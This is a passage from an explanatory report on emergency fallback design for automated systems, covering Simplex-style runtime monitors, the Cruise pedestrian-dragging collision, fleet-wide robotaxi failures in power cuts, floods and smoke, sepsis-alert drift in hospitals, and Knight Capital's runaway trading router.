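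The design depends on a recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the fallback controller in the stopping example only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The vehicle is in the recoverable region as long as its distance from the obstacle is at least its stopping distance, which is 43.3 metres at 20 metres per second.

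The controllers then run in a repeating cycle, here ten times a second:

1. The monitor estimates the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
2. The main controller proposes a command, such as keeping the current speed.
3. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be after one more cycle if it follows that command.
4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, the vehicle follows the main controller. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

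At 46 metres, the main controller keeps control because another cycle at full speed would bring the vehicle only to 44 metres, where it could still stop in time. Another cycle from there would bring it to 42 metres, too close for the brakes to prevent a collision. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback controller at 44 metres, and the vehicle stops with about 70 centimetres to spare.

Most systems have more variables than speed and distance. For a system with roughly linear dynamics, Sha described the recoverable region with a function V(x) = xᵀPx. Here x lists how far each quantity, such as an angle or a speed, is from its target, and P is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance so that V decreases while the fallback controller is running. They scale P so that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is within the system's safety limits. If the fallback controller takes over while V is at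 most 1, the system therefore stays within those limits. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the system moves.

Each part of this design can fail. If a sensor places an obstacle 20 metres too far away, the monitor can calculate correctly from that reading and still leave the main controller in charge. A fallback controller that uses the same sensor shares its errors, so adding one does not protect against them. The switching condition may also trigger too late. If the engineers assumed dry-road braking of 6 metres per second squared and the road was wet, the vehicle would switch at 44 metres when it needed 77.

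Making the condition more cautious can cause other accidents if the monitor then treats every doubt as an emergency. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, from a later recall, describes vehicles braking unexpectedly, in some cases because the software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. This increased the risk that a driver following closely would hit them from behind.

A hazard can also appear when the vehicle is already outside the recoverable region. If someone steps from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, no fallback controller can stop the vehicle in time if it needs 43 metres, though braking will still make the impact less severe. Finally, the fallback response may be wrong for the situation. Stopping is usually safe for a road vehicle, but not on a railway crossing.

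Two later versions of the architecture relax some of its requirements. One of them, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan et al., 2020), adds a module that retrains a neural controller while the system is running. If the neural controller outputs an unrecoverable action, the fallback controller takes over, and the system can return control to the neural controller later. This comes closest to correcting a rule during an emergency, but the fallback controller has to make the system safe first, and the retraining follows a procedure engineers wrote in advance. The retrained controller could also have new faults, so it still needs the fallback.

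*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use a fallback controller that engineers have not verified beforehand. Before the system follows a command from the main controller, a monitor checks a complete sequence of fallback commands that could follow it. If the sequence is safe, the system stores it and carries out the command. If not, the system follows the safe sequence from the previous cycle. The check has to finish within each cycle, and it depends on accurate predictions of how the system and its surroundings will move.

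### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian crossed the far side of the intersection against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

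The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had requested braking by then. The software sent the command only 0.25 seconds before contact, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

A system that waited until the pedestrian had landed would have had no time to recognise her. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, so a system that treated the first collision as a warning would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first, a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car would have had enough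 time if it had responded immediately.

Koopman also points out that the car kept accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It was travelling at about 13.5 miles per hour when she left the lane and 18.4 when she landed back in it. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 9.8 metres to stop from 18.4 miles per hour but only 6.1 from 13.5. She was 6.55 metres away. The calculation doesn't use Cruise's actual braking values, but it shows how a choice made several seconds before an emergency can determine whether the car can stop in time.

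Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the company's software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, the software used a less severe response, stopping in the outermost lane.

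The software located the impact using the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it treated every object other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person. That precaution was sensible, but it did not protect her from an error about her position.

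A second error, in the car's map, also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, with her underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and was already pulling over when the remote assistants connected.

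The maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended after 20 because her body was obstructing the left rear wheel, and a monitor meant for vehicle malfunctions detected that this wheel was turning differently from the others. The software had not detected that a person was trapped. The monitor put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, one of five that ranged from a minor defect that still let the car finish its shift to one that required it to stop quickly in its lane. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the monitor triggered a stop, and the car came to rest 3 seconds later.

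People did not get the information in time either, much as Wiener had warned. The car first sent the remote assistants a 3-second video that showed only the collision. A 14-second version, sent about three minutes after the impact, also left out the dragging. Some assistants had seen the car pulling over on the live connection, but they were contractors in Arizona, and the company's incident team in San Francisco apparently did not learn what they had seen. The team discussed how to correct news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident, an engineer looked at the remote assistance data and told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

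The car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should have stayed where it was until a remote assistant confirmed that it could move, or that Cruise should have kept a safety driver in the vehicle. The car pulled over because a stationary car can cause another collision. San Francisco officials had also complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic and emergency crews, which Koopman thinks may have influenced the design. He still argues that no vehicle should move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath.

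On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should stop its fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Engineers then spent about three weeks searching past driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. They estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision was about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, although one event is weak evidence.

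California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. It recalled 950 copies of the driving system to update the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The company installed the update first on test cars with human supervisors. In January, Cruise also acknowledged the error in the map and wrote that it had updated the software to address the underlying issues.

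Most of this account comes from Cruise or from firms it paid. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautioned that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. But Cruise had little reason to invent the central finding. Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed. In this report's terms, the fault was in the decision rule itself, which triggered a side-impact response on evidence too poor to establish where the pedestrian was.

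### Choosing emergency rules in advance

Judging a self-driving car like a driver who had half a second to react overlooks the time people had to decide how the car should respond. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids make a related point about the trolley problem in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). In that thought experiment, somebody has to decide on the spot whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Nyholm and Smids argue that programming a car for accidents is different because groups of people decide in advance how it should respond to a range of situations, with time to deliberate and consult others. These groups also have to plan under uncertainty and answer for the result, whereas the thought experiment specifies exactly what will happen and leaves legal responsibility aside.

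The Cruise case mostly supports them. Cruise's engineers had written down the purpose of the pullover maneuver and the criteria for where a car could stop. The car started moving again after a twentieth of a second, but it was following a policy that people had years to examine. A human driver who panicked and drove on might deserve some sympathy for the lack of time, but Cruise cannot use that excuse for its policy.

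Deliberation also allows a comparison that nobody can make during an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stationary car waiting for a remote assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, because another vehicle might run into it, and that moving the car will seriously injure anyone trapped underneath. Waiting is then safer whenever the probability that someone is trapped is greater than 1 in 10,000. After the car has just hit a person it can no longer locate, that probability must be far higher. Engineers could have worked this out beforehand, and the answer would have been the same for a front or side impact.

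But this argument can obscure the limits of advance deliberation. People choose a response for a category of situations, and the machine then has milliseconds to decide which category it is in. People at Cruise chose to have cars pull over after certain side collisions. One car dragged a pedestrian, which nobody there had chosen, because its sensors put the collision in that category by mistake. Software was now making the split-second judgment that a driver would have made, so the people deliberating also needed to ask how often the software would be wrong and what would happen when it was.

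They may also leave out situations that seem too unlikely. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but it is much less unusual for a person to end up under a car after a collision. A policy of waiting would have covered that situation without anyone having to foresee the Nissan's involvement.

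A human driver is still a useful minimum standard for the car. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Engineers could have used the finding about the alert driver when they wrote the rule, and because they had more time than any driver, they should be able to do at least as well.

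Nyholm and Smids' argument applies less well to learned controllers. If a neural network controls braking and steering in an emergency, its developers have chosen the training examples and the objective, but they may never have decided what it should do when somebody is lying under the car. A separate fallback controller with a short list of responses lets them discuss and test specific responses, even if the rest of the driving system is learned.

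## What if an emergency affects a whole fleet?

Cruise's remote assistants had one car to deal with on the night of the collision. A power cut or an earthquake can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes, because every car in a fleet runs the same decision rule and the same unusual condition reaches many of them together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several units fail at once, although planners expected them to fail one at a time.

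An average failure rate doesn't show whether cars fail separately or all at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each car fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the operator deals with about one failed car a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If instead the only cause of failure is a citywide condition that occurs on one day in 1,000, the operator goes almost three years on average without a failure, and then all 1,000 cars fail on the same day. Both fleets average one failure a day, so the formula for expected further failures gives the same result for both.

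Backups have the same problem. If two backup computers each fail once in 1,000 uses, independently of each other, they will both fail once in a million uses. Reliability engineers often estimate β, the share of failures that have a common cause. If β is 10%, the computers fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. When two copies of one program receive the same input, β for software faults is close to 100%, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

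### When every car asks for help

Robotaxi companies use people as the backup for situations that the software finds doubtful. This works as long as the doubtful situations are rare and scattered. How many requests the staff can handle depends on their number and on how long each answer takes:

answers per minute = assistants / minutes per answer

Suppose 20 assistants each need 2 minutes to answer a request, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 5 requests a minute, so on average half of the assistants are free. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula predicts that fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

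Then the power fails, and the cars send 25 requests a minute. The assistants still answer 10, so the queue grows by 15 every minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour. Even if requests then fall back to 5 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 5 a minute and takes another hour to clear, so a 20-minute disturbance causes 80 minutes of delays.

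A real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, since a car already waiting doesn't send another request. But a car waiting in a traffic lane blocks other cars, which may then need help too. Assistants may also take longer to answer when the video shows a crowded intersection. At 3 minutes per answer, the same 20 people can give fewer than 7 answers a minute.

To keep up with 25 requests a minute, the company would need more than 50 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also reduce the number of requests, or let one assistant answer for every car in a district. Outsiders have little information about which companies have prepared for such a surge. US Senator Ed Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after his inquiry found that companies' policies, standards and staff qualifications varied widely.

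### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and drivers had to swerve around them. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, also reported that robotaxis blocked arterial roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

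Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but that a car occasionally requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the existing congestion.

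Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The number is hard to interpret because the company did not publish how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. If 2% of those crossings had gone badly, that would be 140 blocked intersections in one day. The successful crossings suggest that the four-way-stop rule usually worked and that the trouble came from the confirmation step.

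Stopping and asking a person is the safe response to most robotaxi failures, but during the San Francisco power cut that response was itself the failure, because the stopped cars blocked intersections. Halting the whole fleet where it stood would have left them blocked, which made the problem harder to contain. As the power cut continued and city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

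Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that by the following Tuesday Waymo had announced a correction. It was sending all its cars an update with information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update should reduce the number of requests, which is a sensible place to start, but the reduction has to be large. In the queueing example, halving the 25 requests a minute would still leave the 20 assistants falling behind.

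The same confirmation rule becomes riskier as a fleet grows, because twice as many cars will send about twice as many requests. Waymo acknowledged this when it said it was adapting the checks to its current scale. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, and Koopman want companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, with proof that they can cope when many cars fail together. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman treated the power cut as a warning and said that an earthquake would have caused real trouble. An earthquake could damage roads and traffic lights, as well as the phone networks that remote assistants need to reach the cars.

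### Smoke and hand signals

Fires and crashes are local emergencies, but every car in the fleet has the same rule for dealing with them. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), smoke hid the scene, which firefighters had not yet marked with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Afterwards, first responders used cones to close two of the three lanes. Nobody was injured.

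Zoox found no similar event in its records, but all 105 of its cars had the software, which had been on public roads since 23 April. The company's safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, and the update reached the cars on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. In the meantime, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. The first version of the report, dated 8 July, doesn't give a date for this change. In the amended version of 16 July, Zoox put it after the recall decision, which would mean the cars drove for at least 17 days with only the earlier precautions. In both versions, Zoox left the field for the cause of the defect blank and didn't describe how it tested the update.

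On the day Zoox filed its first report, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a clear pattern over several months of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In automotive safety engineering, this means that a system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation.

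Morrison was right to reject the label. A given car may seldom meet a fire, but a city has fires and crashes every day, and a large fleet will keep meeting them. If a car comes upon an emergency scene once every 20,000 miles (an invented rate), a fleet that drives two million miles a week will come upon 100 of them a week. The letter included a request for meetings by the end of July but no performance test or deadline for repairs. The accompanying NHTSA announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions national competency standards for automated vehicles, which the agency had only begun to develop.

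Waymo's recall over manual traffic control concerned what a car should do after it loses sight of the person directing traffic. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, officers were directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May 2026. One of them signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

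The car had recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, but it apparently stopped applying the command once a passing truck blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would know that the order to wait still applied. To correct this, engineers have to decide how long a command should last. If it expires after 5 seconds, a truck that blocks the view for 10 can lead to the same crash. If it lasts until the officer gives another one, the car may wait indefinitely after the officer has gone home. Asking a remote assistant would resolve most of these cases, but in a citywide power cut, with officers at many intersections, the requests would queue up again.

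Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, along with another about closed freeway lanes, for which it had no repair yet (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The recall came 13 days after the update was complete, so it told the public about a danger that, according to the company, no longer existed. In the six months between the crash and the recall, police officers directing traffic by hand had no recall notice to warn them that a stopped Waymo might move off when it lost sight of them.

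### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Common-cause failures can also occur in systems other than vehicles, and they can develop gradually. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a risk score from measurements such as temperature, heart rate and laboratory results, and a high score triggered an alert. Its weights were based on data from patients treated years earlier. In early 2020, hospitals began to fill with COVID-19 patients who had fever and fast breathing, while many healthier patients were absent because hospitals had cancelled planned operations.

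Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient rose by a factor of about 2.2 (1.43/0.65). The share of patients with an alert on a given day went from 9% to 21%. As with the remote assistants in San Francisco, the extra work reached nurses and doctors when they had the least time for it.

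The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts caused by the change in patients, and notes that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model's code and weights were the same as before. Its rule had become wrong because the world changed, so returning to an older version would not have helped.

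Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, and a count of alerts doesn't separate these from false alarms. Switching the model off therefore risked losing some useful warnings, though the loss was probably modest. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on pre-pandemic patients at the same hospital and found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the study's method, and in 2022 it released a revised model that it advised hospitals to train on their own patients' data.

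Hospitals that monitor such models now usually track how often the model gives an alert, how many alerts turn out to be right, and whether the patients still resemble those in the training data. A hospital that tracks only the total number of patients with alerts could easily miss a change as large as the one in 2020. If a hospital has 500 patients and 9% normally have an alert each day, that is 45 patients, and random variation will rarely push the number above 64 (three standard deviations). If the hospital then has only 325 patients and 21% have alerts, the number is 68, barely over the limit. But the limit for the share of patients with alerts is about 14%, and 21% is far above it.

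US hospitals still monitor predictive models unevenly. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that recommends continued monitoring after a model enters use, but the guidance is voluntary.

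### Correcting the rule during the emergency or afterwards

When a whole fleet fails for hours, engineers rarely have time to find out what else a new rule would change, but the temptation to send it out at once is strong. An error in the update would be another common-cause failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old rule will block 3 ambulances during the rest of a power cut. An untested update has a 90% chance of preventing all these delays, but a 10% chance of containing an error that blocks 40 ambulances. The update would block an expected 0.1 × 40 = 4 ambulances, so leaving the old rule in place is better, even though the update would probably work. If the company can park the cars out of the way, that is likely to be better than either option. The Michigan hospital had an even easier choice, because its staff could look for sepsis without the model.

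In some emergencies, this reasoning favours the update. If cars are trapped and cannot park, or if a medical system has no substitute, the harm from the old rule may be great enough to justify a small risk of regression. Changes that only restrict what the machines do are also easier to justify at short notice than changes that permit something new. Waymo imposed such a restriction during its flooding recall when it tightened its weather limits, a change NHTSA classed as an interim remedy. An update that makes cars cross dark intersections more decisively permits more, so it needs more testing. Waymo announced that update three days after the power cut and did not say how it had tested the change.

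Waiting until the emergency is over allows better tests, but engineers then tend to design the correction around the event they have just studied. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in small power cuts but failed in a large one. Giving cars information about regional power cuts addresses that failure, but it may do little after an earthquake or during a wildfire, when cars request help for other reasons. Zoox's update likewise deals with smoke, one of several signs of an emergency in NHTSA's letter. A correction can fail even in a second event of much the same type. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer of 2026 after a recall over construction zones, but had stopped it again by November because cars were entering closed lanes, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

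Corrections for different emergencies can also conflict. After the power cut, Waymo wanted its cars to hesitate less at dark intersections, but after the crash in May, it wanted them to stay put when an officer had told them to wait. No evidence connects the December update with that crash, but both situations can occur at the same corner, since police directed traffic by hand at many intersections during the power cut. If engineers test the first correction only with dark signals and the second only with a visible officer at a working signal, they will miss the case where the signal is dark and a bus hides the officer.

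On balance, it is better to contain the emergency first and correct the rule afterwards wherever the machines can stop without causing harm. The correction should then address whatever part of the failure could recur in a different emergency. In San Francisco, that part was having more requests than people could answer while the cars waited in traffic. Engineers can test for this without knowing what the next emergency will be, by simulating a whole fleet that requests help at once and gets no reply for half an hour. If the simulated cars are still standing in the intersections at the end, the rule needs more work.

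## What can be done before a repair exists?

Before engineers have a repair, an operator can warn the people who use the system, narrow its operating conditions, disable one of its functions, return to an earlier version, or shut the system down. The milder measures keep more of the service running, but they depend more on a good guess about what triggers the fault.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
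|---|---|---|---|
| Warning operators | Hours to days | Attention and some training | People miss the warning or don't recognise the situation |
| Narrowing the operating conditions | Minutes to hours, if the operator controls the machines | Service lost in certain places or weather | The trigger also occurs outside the restricted conditions |
| Disabling a function | Minutes to hours | That function, even where it worked | Something else depended on it |
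| Rollback | Minutes on a server, days for a fleet of aircraft | Every other improvement in the new version | The old version has the fault too, or no longer fits its surroundings |
| Full stop | Seconds to order, sometimes hours to complete | The whole service | The stopped system causes harm itself |

A warning does not change the machine, so it relies on people who may be busy when the machine fails. The FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots had this weakness. To narrow the operating conditions, the operator has to define the dangerous situations by things it can check in advance, such as rainfall or speed limits, and these may not exactly match the situations that cause the fault. Disabling a function requires only a rougher idea of when the fault occurs. For example, according to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones.

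Rollback is attractive when trouble begins just after an update. Airlines reinstalled earlier flight-control software on thousands of Airbus A320s in November 2025, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it in April 2025. Stopping the system completely requires no knowledge of the fault, so it is the natural choice when nobody understands what is happening, provided the system can stop safely.

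### Waymo's flooding recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going. Since the car had detected the hazard, the fault lay in the decision rule, which could make a car on faster roads slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank.

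The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the times and places where they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It was able to restrict all 3,791 vehicles that quickly because it owns them and had no customers or dealers to contact. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so on paper the defective version no longer existed. But the cars still had the rule that had sent one of them into the water. Waymo had only made them less likely to encounter the situation that triggered it. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

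The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, when a sudden downpour and clogged drains flooded streets across the city. An empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo said this was the only car in Atlanta that needed recovery and that a handful of others were delayed.

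Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in one of the other cars. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. It first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through in the next lane.

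Knudsen's account suggests a fault beyond the one described in the filing. The filing concerns cars that detect water and slow down, but hers apparently drove into the second flood without slowing, so it may not have recognised the water. A restriction written for faster roads might not have covered that street even if the alert had come in time. Weather-based controls also would not help with a flood caused by a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood with a cause like that, and Waymo did not answer.

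Any restriction that depends on an alert leaves cars at risk from the time the streets flood until the last car has left the area. Suppose the alert comes 15 minutes after the streets flood and the cars need another 20 minutes to leave. If 100 cars are on the road, and each meets a flooded lane once in 20 hours of driving in such conditions, the fleet will meet about three flooded lanes in those 35 minutes (100 × 35/60 ÷ 20). The company can avoid this risk by pausing its service whenever forecasters expect heavy rain. But if they expect it on 30 afternoons a year and streets flood on only three of them, the company will pause its service on 27 afternoons when no streets flood.

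Waymo chose to give up more service, and by 25 May it had suspended its cars in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). Service resumed over the summer in drier places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, and in September in San Antonio. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists the changes Waymo had made by then: alerts that respond faster to changing weather, better floodwater detection, and adjusted navigation. In October the company opened the service to all riders in the city. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions floodwater detection as one of the reasons for the pause.

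Waymo has released new software, but it is unclear whether the company considers it the permanent remedy or has filed the amended report that NHTSA demanded. Waymo did describe a software remedy for its freeway recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Without a similar description for flooding, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has changed the rule that failed in April. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because the car in San Antonio had detected the water.

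Two Waymo cars got stuck during heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). One stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and drivers had to go around it. The other idled in the middle of a road and instructed its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused service in the city at about 11 a.m., after its cars had already blocked intersections. If the cars stopped because they had recognised the water, Waymo had made them less likely to drive into a flood but more likely to block traffic.

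Five days later, Waymo shut down its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, as the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. The company gave no date for resuming service. Keeping its cars off the road was still its most dependable protection against floods seven months after the accident in San Antonio.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

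Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, could have disconnected its faulty system without putting anybody in physical danger. On 1 August 2012 its staff left the system running while they looked for the fault, and one of their attempts to contain the problem made it worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

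Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send several orders for 200 and stop when it had bought 1,000.

An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The function would now send orders indefinitely if activated, but nothing activated it for seven years.

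In July 2012, Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code from all eight of the router's servers at the same time. A technician missed one server, and the firm did not require a second person to check the work.

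The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight employees from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and sent orders in rapid succession, no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold.

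Knight's technology team tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. The new code was working, but the team had reason to suspect it because the trouble began the morning it went into use. They removed it from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. If the eight servers received equal shares of these orders, the rollback raised the proportion that went wrong from one eighth to all of them.

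A rollback restores a program but not the messages, data and other programs around it. To return safely to the old version, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders with the flag. A team about to roll back a system under pressure should ask what else has changed since the old version last worked. At Knight, those changes included a new meaning for the flag and a counter that had been moved seven years earlier.

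In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Disconnecting the router ended the faulty trading but left Knight holding these positions, so even a trading program can stop in an unsafe state.

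An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner than the staff did. Many of the unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At an even pace, the positions grew by almost $150 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Enforcing such a low limit might have interrupted normal business, because the account also held positions from other sources, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Senior employees saw the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool generated no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

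Knight also had no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rough calculation would have provided some. If disconnecting the router costs $1 million in lost business and a real fault costs $10 million a minute, about Knight's average, then taking ten minutes to confirm the fault puts $100 million at risk. It is better to disconnect first if the chance of a real fault is above 1%, and a flood of unexplained trades makes the chance far higher.

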